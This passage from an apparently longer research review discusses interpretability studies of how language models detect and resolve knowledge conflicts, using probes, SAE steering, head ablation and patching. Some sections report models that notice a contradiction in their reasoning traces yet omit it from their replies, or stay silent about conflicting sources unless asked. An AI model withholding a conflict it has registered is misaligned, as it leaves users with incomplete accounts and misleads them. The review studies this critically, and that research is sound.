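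Assefa and Cho's control prompts test more directly whether the signal reflects conflict. For 100 questions, they compared contradictory documents with two copies of the same document, with a single document, and, in a separate run, with a document and its paraphrase. The neuron signal at the answer was larger under contradiction than in any of these controls (p < 0.001 for each), while two copies and a single document did not differ significantly. The gap was even clearer on 55 questions where the model, asked without any documents, gave neither document's answer. So the number of documents, their length and the model's memory are unlikely to explain the signal.

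But a marker of the answer's source could produce the same pattern without the model ever comparing the documents. Such a marker should be weak when two documents agree, because the answer then has no single source. A lone document counts as the first, and the signal is weaker for first documents even in conflicting prompts, where it averaged −1.3 for answers from the first document and +5.0 for answers from the second. Assefa and Cho may be right that the signal is a source commitment that depends on conflict, but the controls establish only a correlation, and the steering experiment changed which side the state favoured without separately testing the effect of conflict.

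### Making the model report the conflict

Unless asked, Qwen rarely said that the documents disagreed. It acknowledged the conflict in 10.9% of 1,443 responses, as labelled by another language model. When Assefa and Cho told it to describe any disagreement before answering, it did so in 35.3% of 1,500 responses. In 22.4% it reported the conflict and took no side, and in the other responses that reported it, Qwen still favoured one document.

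To find a direction for disclosure, they compared responses that reported the conflict with responses that did not, all under the same instruction. The direction worked best at layer 17, at the last position before the response began, with an AUROC of 0.767. It separated responses that took no side from plain one-sided answers fairly well (0.854), but it barely separated those one-sided answers from responses that reported the conflict and then leaned towards a document (0.615). It may therefore track reluctance to choose a document as much as willingness to disclose the conflict.

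The steering test used 109 new cases in which the model had not mentioned the disagreement despite the instruction, all on questions where it had recalled neither answer without the documents. Assefa and Cho steered from the end of the prompt through the first 12 tokens of the response. In their strongest run they added a second direction, at layer 23, that separates noncommittal responses from decided ones.

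| Steering | Responses that report the conflict, out of 109 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Layer 17, strength 6 | 20 |
| Layer 17, strength 8 | 29 |
| Layer 17, strength 10, with layer 23, strength 12 | 46 |

The first row is zero because the experiment included only cases where the model had not mentioned the disagreement. Of the 46 responses in the last row, 27 took no side. Another 56 of the 109 were still plain one-sided answers under this steering. The last run added the second direction and also used a stronger edit at layer 17, so we can't tell from the table how much each change contributed to the rise from 29 to 46.

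In the Pokémon example, the model without steering answered 1989 and ignored the other date. With steering at layer 17, it wrote that Document 1 gave 1996 and Document 2 gave 1989, and that the context alone could not settle the matter. The steering vector is the same for every question and contains neither date, so the model must have retrieved both from the prompt. This means it had not lost the other date when it answered only 1989.

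This doesn't mean that the model had already noticed the contradiction, because the vector may have pushed it towards opening with "The documents", after which it looked up what each one said. As with source choice, every prompt used to derive this direction contained a conflict, so the direction distinguishes between disclosing a conflict and staying silent about it, not between conflict and agreement. Assefa and Cho don't report a control that applies the same steering to documents that agree. If the model then reported a disagreement that wasn't there, the vector would be triggering a style of response.

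They argue that source choice and disclosure are separate internal states, since the two are easiest to decode at different layers and tokens. The pattern is similar in Gemma, at layers 12 and 17, though they did not try to steer its disclosure. Some of this separation could come from the labels, because the source label concerns the answer tokens while the disclosure label concerns the whole response. Steering each state and measuring its effect on the other outcome would be a stronger test.

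### Silence with simpler causes

A model's silence about a conflict can sometimes be explained without referring to its internal states. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents, models that act by calling software tools, when their stored memories contradicted their written procedures. In 876 of the 887 runs where an agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, it wrote no text. Across all 1,383 runs, agents mentioned the conflict in 5.1% and stopped to ask in 5.9%. For most of these agents, the reply format left no room to mention the conflict. Telling one model, GPT-OSS, how to resolve conflicts also reduced the share of its text responses that raised an explicit exception, from 31 of 79 to 11 of 53.

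Models can often identify a conflict that they don't mention. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. While doing ordinary tasks in those roles, they declared it in 22% and hinted at some tension in another 36%. The direct answers rule out a general inability to recognise such conflicts, but they are weaker evidence that the models recognised them during the tasks, because a direct question prompts a comparison they might not otherwise make.

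### Conflicts noticed and then dropped

Reasoning traces, the text that many models write before their final reply, are better evidence of what a model noticed on a particular task, though users often don't see them. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) compared traces with replies in five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper tested conflicts between a document and the model's own knowledge, not between two documents.

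They began with 150 multiple-choice questions from three sources and kept only those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They then placed a passage supporting a wrong answer before each question and asked for a justification of two to four sentences, followed by the answer letter. Each model answered each question five times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the justification and the trace each pointed out a clash between the passage's main claim and what the answering model knew.

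Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications mentioned it. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, which Luo, Rath and colleagues describe as a conflict that the model notices and then drops. Claude flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning.

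A trace has more room than a four-sentence justification, so length could explain some of the omissions. Claude's results show that length doesn't explain all of them, and that a trace is an incomplete record of what a model has registered. When a trace does mention the conflict, though, it is more direct evidence that the model recognised the conflict than any probe in Assefa and Cho's study provides. A purely behavioural experiment can't identify what then led the model to leave the conflict out of its reply.

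In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were also much more likely to keep the correct answer rather than follow the document. Noticing the conflict may not be why they kept it, because a less convincing document would make a model both more likely to flag the conflict and less likely to follow the document. Some responses, most visibly from Gemini and Qwen, flagged the conflict and followed the document anyway.

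A second experiment used more realistic requests, such as a user asking for help updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds with a document that recommends the wrong procedure. The five models also rated how plausible each document was, from 0 for scientifically impossible to 3 for consistent with established knowledge. In their final responses, they flagged nearly all the conflicts at the bottom of the scale but only about 25% at the top. The unflagged conflicts include both those the models never noticed and those they noticed but didn't mention, because the figures cover only final responses.

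## When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, can the outcome be changed from inside?

Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is Rome" and must then name the capital of France. The prompt supplies the answer "Rome", and the model's weights supply "Paris". An edit to the model's internal states could switch its answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in two ways. It could change a conflict signal so that later layers rely less on the document, or it could strengthen "Paris" directly without affecting any representation of the conflict. Both produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the output alone which one happened.

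The early evidence came from probes. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer it gave without one. They then probed the model's state at the end of the prompt. Accuracy at distinguishing the two kinds of passage was no better than chance in the early layers, began to improve around layer 8, and reached about 90% at layer 14. Other probes, trained only on contradictory passages, predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory, and their accuracy improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model detects the conflict before it chooses a source. That may be right, but the gap is only two layers, and the layer where a linear probe works best need not be the one where the network computes the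 property.

### Steering the choice of source

The same researchers, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), then tried to control the choice with a method called SpARE, described in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They sorted prompts with contradictory passages by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, and kept the few SAE latents whose activity was most informative about the outcome. Some of these were more active before answers from the passage, and the rest before answers from memory.

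To push the model towards memory, SpARE lowers the passage latents and raises the memory latents:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \sum_i \big[\max(m_i - z_i,\, 0) - \min(z_i,\, c_i)\big]\, d_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the current value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. For a passage latent, $c_i$ is its average value before passage answers and $m_i$ is zero. For a memory latent, $m_i$ is its average value before memory answers and $c_i$ is zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit never removes more of a latent than is present and never adds more than its average value, so it is gentler than adding a fixed vector. These limits are not guaranteed for larger values of $\alpha$.

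SpARE's edit worked best in the middle layers. On NQSwap, a benchmark of questions with contradictory passages, steering Llama3-8B toward memory raised its share of remembered answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, and steering it toward the passage raised its share of answers from the passage from 42.7% to 77.7%. Adding examples to the prompt that followed the desired source achieved much of the same effect without editing the model's states, raising the shares to 43.7% and 73.4%. On another benchmark, however, examples that followed the passage had the opposite effect, while SpARE still worked.

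The ablations are harder to interpret. When the latents for the unwanted source were removed without adding the others, the model gave no correct answers from either source. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that they had removed the features behind the original behaviour. But if those latents only made the model favour the passage, it should have given some remembered answers once they were removed. It seems more likely that removing them damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

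Steering with SpARE towards memory made the conflict probe worse at distinguishing contradictory prompts from supporting ones, and steering towards the passage made it better. The edit may have weakened or strengthened a conflict signal, but a simpler explanation is that it changed which answer the model was about to give. When the passage supports the model's memory, the model is about to give its remembered answer, so any state pushed towards a remembered answer will resemble the states from supporting prompts. Zhao and colleagues selected the latents by which answer the model gave, not by whether a conflict was present. The experiment is good evidence that SpARE can control which source the model uses, but weak evidence that it does so through a conflict signal.

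### Attention heads that supply the rival answers

A model may be able to choose between a document and its memory without an internal signal that the two conflict. Suppose the heads that copy from the document add 4 to the logit of "Rome", and the heads that recall facts add 3 to the logit of "Paris". "Rome" wins by 1. If an experimenter silences the copying heads, "Paris" wins.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave roughly this account of their results in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They found "memory heads" and "context heads" in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL, and located the conflict at the point where the outputs of these heads meet. Their method, PH3, finds the heads by patching. To test a head, they ran the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the false capital replaced by an unknown token. They then reran the original prompt, taking that head's output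 from the altered copy and holding every other head at its original output. They scored the head's importance by the change in the gap between the two answers.

Across eight models, setting the most important context heads to zero raised the share of remembered capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, while zeroing the most important memory heads raised the share of capitals taken from the document from 50.3% to 88.8%. Telling GPT-2 XL in the prompt to answer from memory reduced its remembered answers from 59.2% to 12.5%. In that model, zeroing the heads that Jin and colleagues had found using capitals also worked for official languages (42.2% to 74.4%), but less well for continents (41.5% to 53.1%). They caution that these heads may have other functions, and they did not measure how zeroing them affects the model's other abilities.

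Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that the same head can favor the model's memory on one prompt and the document on another. In Gemma-2b, removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13 when the contradiction was a single sentence. When the contradiction was a coherent, persuasive paragraph, removing the same head lowered that probability by 0.17. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. A head's contribution depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a head labeled a "memory head" on one kind of prompt may not act as one on another.

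The same dependence makes it risky to edit several heads at once. With persuasive paragraphs, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Editing the best head raised it to 0.12 and editing the best three raised it to 0.24, but editing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Editing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may no longer behave as they did when tested alone.

Li and colleagues' method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids some of this. It selects heads whose effect has the same direction with or without a conflict, and whether the contradiction is short or long. It saves those heads' outputs in the first run and adds scaled copies of them in the second, so each addition comes from an undisturbed run. The table gives Gemma-2b's accuracy, averaged over six kinds of fact, when the aim was to recover the remembered answer.

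| Prompt | No edit | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 78.1% | 61.2% | 79.1% |
| One contradictory sentence | 11.3% | 41.1% | 75.3% |
| Persuasive paragraph | 0.2% | 42.4% | 73.4% |

A version that edited the same heads in a single run reached 59.4% and 52.7% on the two kinds of contradiction, so much of the gain comes from the second run. The top row supports the claim about mixed heads, since removing heads that supposedly draw on the document also worsened recall when the document contradicted nothing.

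Neither method tests a conflict signal, because Li and colleagues chose heads by how much they raised the probability of the desired answer, and PH3 scores them by the gap between the answers. Gemma gave the correct answer to almost none of the persuasive-paragraph prompts, yet editing a few heads recovered it in most cases. The model therefore still had the knowledge that the document had overridden.

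### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for a single direction in the model's internal states that controls whether it answers from the context or from memory. They compared relevant and irrelevant contexts that mentioned the same false answer. For a mountain ridge in Antarctica, the relevant context said that the ridge was in the Americas, while the irrelevant one said that the Americas had become a popular source of heirloom seeds. They averaged the states for each kind of context over 27 types of fact, then subtracted the relevant average from the irrelevant one to get what they call the *arbitration vector*.

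This design holds the false answer constant, which rules out a vector that only favours particular words. But every relevant context was also false, so the vector could encode relevance, contradiction or both. Testing relevant contexts that agreed with the model's memory would have distinguished relevance from contradiction.

Adding the vector suppresses copying and subtracting it encourages copying, but suppression took a much larger multiple. A multiple of −3 was enough to make the models copy from a vague context they would otherwise ignore. This worked at the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token, with little loss of fluency. Restoring recall took a multiple of +30 and worked only at the tokens of the false answer. This raised the share of correct answers on one benchmark from near zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B and about 74% in T5Gemma-2B, but only to 25% in a smaller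 OLMo model. It also sharply raised *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is, which suggests that the edit disrupted the models' language.

An edit of +30 is thirty times the natural gap between the two kinds of context. After the edit, attention to the false answer fell in later layers and attention to the subject of the question rose. This suggests that the edit makes the false answer hard to copy, leaving the remembered one. Farahani and colleagues describe this as jamming, which seems apt. It explains the recovery without assuming that the edit changed a conflict signal.

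The asymmetry may partly reflect the prompt, as Farahani and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and otherwise to use their own knowledge, which would make copying easier to induce. They also describe earlier work by Minder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to follow either source on request and found a one-dimensional "knob" in a single layer that adjusts how much the model relies on the context. A model could have such a knob without detecting whether the sources disagree.

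### Conflicts within memory

Pham and colleagues tested whether they could change a model's answer when both conflicting answers come from training, so there is no document to suppress. Their invented biographies gave some people two universities. They trained a second copy of each model on only one of the two biographies, then transplanted the output of an attention layer from this clean copy into the conflicted model at the last token of the question. They counted the transplant as a success if the conflicted model's answer switched to the university the clean copy had learned.

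Patching worked less often when the test was repeated with a dataset about real subjects. The study also tested JuICE, amplifying fivefold 30 attention heads that favoured the desired answer. The table shows the share of answers that switched, with patching results taken from the best layer.

| Model | Layer patching, invented people | Layer patching, real subjects | JuICE, invented people | JuICE, real subjects |
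|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.214 | 0.141 | 0.960 | 0.777 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.619 | 0.425 | 0.915 | 0.573 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.665 | 0.303 | 0.994 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.586 | 0.274 | 0.839 | 0.483 |

Pham and colleagues used real subjects, many of which had probably appeared in the models' earlier training data, but they planted the contradictions themselves. They took true statements, added versions with a false fact substituted, and continued training the models on both. They also describe scoring whole names for the real subjects and only the first token for the invented ones, which could account for part of the drop.

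Even so, another result points to a difference between invented people and real subjects. Discarding heads that contributed strongly to both answers left an average of 13.9 heads per question for invented people in OPT-2.7B, compared with 7.1 for real subjects. In Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 7.5 and 5.0. Facts about real subjects have appeared in many contexts during training, so the heads that retrieve the two competing answers probably overlap more. Li and colleagues found the same mixing between documents and memory. The overlap also affects how well ablation works. In OPT-2.7B, silencing only the heads that served the unwanted answer alone switched 99.4% of answers about invented people, up from 47.6% with the unfiltered set, but the filter made almost no difference for real subjects.

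Transplanting a layer from the clean copy comes closer than the earlier methods to removing the conflict itself, because that copy never learned the rival fact. But the transplanted layer also carries the desired answer, and the experiment measured only whether the answer changed. If the transplant had removed a conflict signal, the rise in entropy that Pham and colleagues saw in the last layers should also have disappeared.

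Pham and colleagues also searched for a common conflict mechanism by selecting attention heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the questions. Patching these heads switched 46.9% of answers about invented people and 29.3% about real subjects in Llama-3.2-1B, but under 5% for either group in GPT-2 XL. They conclude that separate circuits probably retrieve each fact, with the stronger circuit determining the answer. They note that their search was coarse and covered only attention heads, so it could have missed a shared mechanism.

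### An image against prior knowledge

Models that process images face the same problem when a picture contradicts what is usually true. A model asked the colour of a blue banana in a picture may answer "yellow". Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, asked whether models fail to encode the blue or encode it and answer "yellow" anyway. They studied ten models on 493 images with altered colours and 727 with altered sizes.

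Probes could read the colour in every case. They recovered it with an AUROC above 0.86 only a tenth of the way through each network, and were about equally confident whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The researchers also measured how far the altered image moved the internal state from the state for a normal image. This distance predicted success on individual images with an AUROC of just 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. These results are good evidence that the errors did not come simply from failing to detect the colour.

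The gap between the logits for the two answers at the final layer did predict success. Across seven models, a larger average gap in favor of the visual answer went with a higher success rate (a rank correlation of 0.847). But the researchers counted a case as a success when the visual answer had the higher logit at that same layer. A larger average gap is therefore almost bound to go with a higher success rate, and the correlation does not show what determines which answer the model favors.

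Nooralahzadeh and colleagues obtained causal evidence by patching. They ran nine of the ten models on images such as the blue banana, but replaced the middle-layer states at every token with those from a normal image, such as a yellow banana. This changed 60–84% of outputs from the visual answer to the usual one. Replacing only the last token's states, the standard method for text, changed 0–1%, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. So the models use the visual information at those positions. But the patch replaces the evidence for blue with evidence for yellow, which removes both the conflict and one of the answers, so "yellow" becomes the right answer for the information the model has.

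The steering experiment comes closer to testing a conflict signal. It added the mean difference between altered and normal images at every token. Since the altered colours varied from object to object, much of the information about any single colour should cancel, and what remains may partly encode that the object looks unusual, though it could also encode traces of the image editing. Adding this direction raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, and a version using SAE latents raised it by 2.0 to 3.8. In InternVL2, the simpler version corrected 16 of about 48 errors and introduced 6 new ones. It worked best in layer 3 and had almost no effect in the layer where the visual answer typically overtakes the usual one, which suggests that the direction strengthened the visual evidence early rather than changing how the model resolves the conflict.

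### Conflict during long reasoning

A conflict may matter at only some steps of a long reasoning trace. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish a conflict in the input from one that is active at a particular step. They collected more than 7,500 traces from three image-and-text models, with conflicts between the image and the text, or between either one and the model's prior knowledge. Another language model marked the passages in which the reasoning relied on incompatible facts. Such passages appeared in 78–90% of the traces, depending on which of the three models produced them.

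A linear probe on the residual stream identified the marked passages with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, using the highest score within each passage. The signal was clearest around layer 20 in the two 7-billion-parameter models and layer 39 in a larger Llama model. Because the labels came from the written reasoning, the probe might partly detect that the model is writing about a discrepancy. Detecting this does not show that the conflict influences the next step.

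The most consistent of their three interventions used this probe to choose words. At each step it took the likeliest next tokens and reweighted them:

$$\tilde p(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{\alpha P_w},$$

where $p(w)$ is the model's probability for token $w$ and $P_w$ is the probe's probability that the state after writing $w$ is free of conflict. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a token with $P_w = 0.9$ gains a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, over one with $P_w = 0.4$. On conflicts between image and text, this cut the measured conflict rate in one model from 0.10 to 0.02. A separate judge, which checked the models' claims against the reliable source, also found about 30% fewer obvious errors.

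This shows that the signal is useful for control, but the method uses the probe only to avoid continuations that would lead to a conflicted state, much as an external filter would, and never edits the state itself. Tang and colleagues did edit the state, by adding a learned direction at a conflict-sensitive layer. In the same model, the conflict rate fell from 0.10 to 0.07 for conflicts between image and text, but rose from 0.15 to 0.20 for conflicts between text and prior knowledge.

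When the text contradicted prior knowledge, they found it easier to push the models towards prior knowledge, the reliable source in these prompts, than towards the false text. Farahani and colleagues reported the opposite. The two studies differ in models, prompts and methods, so neither direction is likely to be easier in general.

### A false claim about a culture

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to isolate a conflict signal. It uses 9,261 scenarios about social norms, set in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host what to do. The documented norm is to open it later. When the prompt named only the country, the advice matched the documented norm in 58.2% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 63.2% for Gemma-3-12B and 74.5% for Qwen-3.5-27B. When the prompt also stated the opposite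 norm, the figures fell to 17.6%, 16.2% and 42.9%.

Probes on a model's internal state just before the answer predicted whether it would resist the false norm, with AUROCs of 0.791, 0.841 and 0.917, well above those of probes given only the words of the prompt. But like the source-choice directions, these probes were trained on the model's eventual answers, so they may be detecting a decision that is already forming.

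Arif and colleagues therefore built another signal without using the answers. They compared states under false and true norms, and kept only the part of the difference that appeared when the prompt named the country. A norm can contradict what the model learned about Indonesia only if the prompt places the scene there, so this step removes much of the effect of the norm's wording. This signal predicted resistance with AUROCs of only 0.575 in Llama and Gemma, and 0.731 in Qwen, the model that resisted most. All three models seem to represent some contradiction, but in two of them it is a weak predictor of what they will do.

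Arif and colleagues restored the better answers by blocking the positions after the user's message from attending to the false norm. This raised resistance from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma, almost equal to the 58.8% and 68.0% that the models reached when the prompt never stated a norm. Blocking attention in a few middle layers achieved most of this effect, and in Llama, blocking just eight heads in those layers was nearly enough. True norms entered the computation at the same layers as false ones. As with PH3, the intervention removed one competing influence but did not make the model better at detecting that the norm was false.

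Training changed the behaviour more than blocking the norm did. After fine-tuning on examples with false norms, the models gave aligned answers in 85–93% of such cases, including for countries absent from the training examples. When the stated norm was true, the share of aligned answers fell only slightly. The models must have learned to treat true and false norms differently, because if they had simply learned to ignore stated norms, that share should have fallen towards the much lower country-only figures. This could mean that fine-tuning made the contradiction they already represented internally influence their answers.

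## Do models represent logical contradiction itself, and does that govern their judgements?

"The bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge opened in 1934" are each believable, but they cannot both be true. A model that represents this incompatibility should have an internal state that responds to the pair but not to either sentence alone. Other states are easily mistaken for this one. Some may respond to any statement that sounds false, such as "some dogs are cats", even if nothing in the prompt contradicts it. Others may respond whenever the model is about to answer "contradiction", "invalid" or "no", whatever the reason.

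*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. Probes were then used to predict two things from the model's internal state just before it answered. The first was whether the statement was actually coherent, which a probe predicted with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 0.79. The second was whether the model would call the statement coherent, which a probe predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. These often differed, because the model called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. The model's state apparently carried clearer information about its verdict than about coherence, but the 0.92 is a rough estimate because the model called only 12 statements coherent. Lee did not alter either signal to test whether it affected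 the verdict.

### Steering that changes the label

Yuan and Vlachos tested 18 models on entailment and contradiction, and 12 of them recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Llama-3.2-1B, their main case, recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions but scored above 99% on entailments, such as inferring "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob". To correct this, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on items it got right and on items it got wrong, and steered the model along that direction at layer 13 of 16. Steering only on the contradiction items raised accuracy on them from 0 to 100%.

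A model that always answered "contradiction" would get the same score. Yuan and Vlachos therefore applied the same steering to 500 entailment items, on which the model had been 99.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the model called 298 of the entailments contradictions. Further controls point to an effect on the label:

| Intervention | Result on contradiction items |
|---|---|
| Steering only at the final label token | 100% correct |
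| Steering only while the model writes its reasoning | 0% correct |
| Adding a constant to the label's logit, without steering | 100% correct |
| Steering with a direction built from shuffled success labels | 100% correct |

The contrast between the first two rows is the most informative. If the vector had helped the model recognise contradictions, steering during the reasoning should have affected the label that followed.

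Yuan and Vlachos warn that their probes may only detect the label a model is about to output. This concern applies to models that sometimes answer "contradiction". Llama-3.2-1B, however, answered "entailment" almost every time, so its correct and incorrect answers differed in their inputs but rarely in their labels. A probe could have separated them by sentence template, for instance by detecting that "Alice is married to Alice" repeats a name.

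The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. According to the text, no strength restored correct answers on contradictions without ruining those on entailments. But a table for Llama lists perfect accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main experiment. If the table is right and covers both kinds of item, weaker steering did correct the contradictions without harming the entailments, and the evidence that steering merely biases the model toward one label applies only at 1.5.

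The benchmark is also an odd test of contradiction. "Alice is married to Alice" is impossible whatever the premise. Another group of items treats "A is next to C" as contradicting "A is next to B" and "B is next to C", although all three statements are true if the three people stand in a triangle.

### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Judging validity therefore involves determining whether the premises contradict the denial of the conclusion. The conclusion need not be true in the real world. For example, "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" together imply that some dogs are cats, provided canines exist.

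In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used 1,280 such syllogisms to separate validity from plausibility. The table shows how often two Qwen models judged validity correctly when they answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0% | 97.3% |
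| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 97.1% |

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both did worse when plausibility pointed to the wrong answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average loss across valid and invalid arguments the *content effect*. It was 34.8 points for Qwen2.5 (39.1 on valid arguments and 30.5 on invalid ones) and 21.3 points for Qwen3.

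They then looked for the cause inside the models. In one task the models judged whether a syllogism was valid, and in another whether a conclusion on its own was true. For each task they computed the mean difference between positive and negative answers at the last token before the answer. Adding or subtracting this vector at its natural length in late layers flipped almost every answer in its own task, while doing so in early layers flipped almost none.

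The validity and plausibility vectors were also similar, with cosines of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity vector was much less similar to two control vectors, one for harmlessness and one for whether one category contains another, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.13. At some late layers, the plausibility vector flipped many validity judgements, and the validity vector flipped many judgements of truth.

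This overlap could lead a model to judge a valid argument invalid, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, and the model answers "valid" when its state has a positive component along the validity direction. The argument's logical form moves the state 1 unit in that direction. Its implausible conclusion moves the state 2 units against the plausibility direction, which is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units against the validity direction. The total is −0.2, so the model answers "invalid". With a cosine of 0.1, the total would be 0.8 and the model would answer correctly.

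Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the vectors were more similar (p = 0.017). But overlap can't fully explain the effect, because when the models wrote out their reasoning first, it fell to 0.096 in Qwen2.5 and 0.014 in Qwen3, while the similarity did not change significantly across all the models tested. Written reasoning may strengthen the logical signal enough to outweigh plausibility. In the example above, a logical contribution of 3 units instead of 1 would give a total of 1.8 despite the overlap.

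It is also unclear what the two vectors share. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the states by the models' answers, so both vectors point from an unfavourable verdict ("invalid" or "false") to a favourable one ("valid" or "true"). The controls make it unlikely that the overlap comes from two-way choices in general, but neither control task involves judging whether something is correct. A general direction for approval would explain the similarity, the cross-steering and the concentration in late layers. Reassigning the answer letters, as Gao and colleagues did with judgements about taboo behaviour, would test part of this explanation.

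### What debiasing achieves

To reduce the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the model's states over all of the validity task and subtracted their average over all of the plausibility task. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's states while it judged validity. They report results from the layer with the best combination of high accuracy and low content effect.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
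|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 82.2% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 96.7% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

After the edit, Qwen2.5 made almost as many errors as before, but they no longer depended much on plausibility, so the edit removed a bias without making the model better at logic. Qwen3's accuracy rose by ten points, to the level it reached with written reasoning. The added vector is the same for every syllogism, so it contains no information about which ones are valid. Qwen3 must already have had that information without fully using it. Most of its errors were valid arguments that it called invalid, so a general push towards "valid" might account for much of the gain.

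Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found that some models did not respond to a fixed steering vector. In such models, adjusting the steering for each input, based on its nearest neighbours among stored examples, improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

### Contradicting a text or adding to it

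A sentence can also be unfaithful to a text by adding a detail that the text neither supports nor rules out. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect sentences that contradict the preceding text or lack support in it. On news summaries with invented details, the probes reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.97 and 0.99. On short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one, as when a bald character goes for a haircut, the score was 0.75. The signal is therefore much clearer for added details than for logical contradictions, though quirks in how GPT-4.1 wrote the false sentences may also have raised the news scores.

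Steering experiments raise the same doubt about what the direction represents. O'Neill and colleagues added the probe's direction at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B as it began to summarise news articles. GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries produced at a strength of +60 contained hallucinations, compared with 35% at −60. But the repetition rate fell from 84% at −60 to below 5% at +60. Ordinary texts that scored lowest on a probe of the same kind also tended to be repetitive. The direction may mainly separate new material from repeated material, and a repetitive summary contains few claims that could contradict the article.

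### A strict test for a violation detector

If a model has a dedicated detector for some kind of violation, removing it should weaken the model's response to violations and leave other inputs alone. Hardy and Padó designed their ablations of grammar-related latents as such a test, though in grammar a sentence conflicts with a rule instead of another statement. The test covered 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on the ungrammatical sentences. To count as violation detectors, the top latents had to pass three criteria in the same layer:

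- Ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, by more than ablating random latents does.
- Ablation changes the log-probability of grammatical sentences by less than 0.05 on average, and does not differ significantly from random ablation in this respect.
- Ablation favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than random ablation does.

Depending on the model, 6 to 13 phenomena passed the criterion for ungrammatical sentences with statistical significance, 0 to 6 passed the stability criterion, and 1 to 5 passed the criterion for a preferential effect. One phenomenon out of 13 passed all three in GPT-2, and none did in the other five models. Ablating only the highest-ranked latent did not prevent the damage to grammatical sentences, so the damage did not come simply from removing too many latents at once.

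The preferential criterion is stricter than its description suggests. Hardy and Padó's formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after ablation, not how much each probability changed. The criterion is met only if ungrammatical sentences end up more probable on average than grammatical ones. For agreement between determiners and nouns in GPT-2, ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and that of grammatical ones by 0.046. This effect looks fairly selective, but it failed the preferential criterion because the grammatical sentences were still more probable. It also failed the stability criterion, because the small change in the log-probability of grammatical sentences differed significantly from the effect of random ablation.

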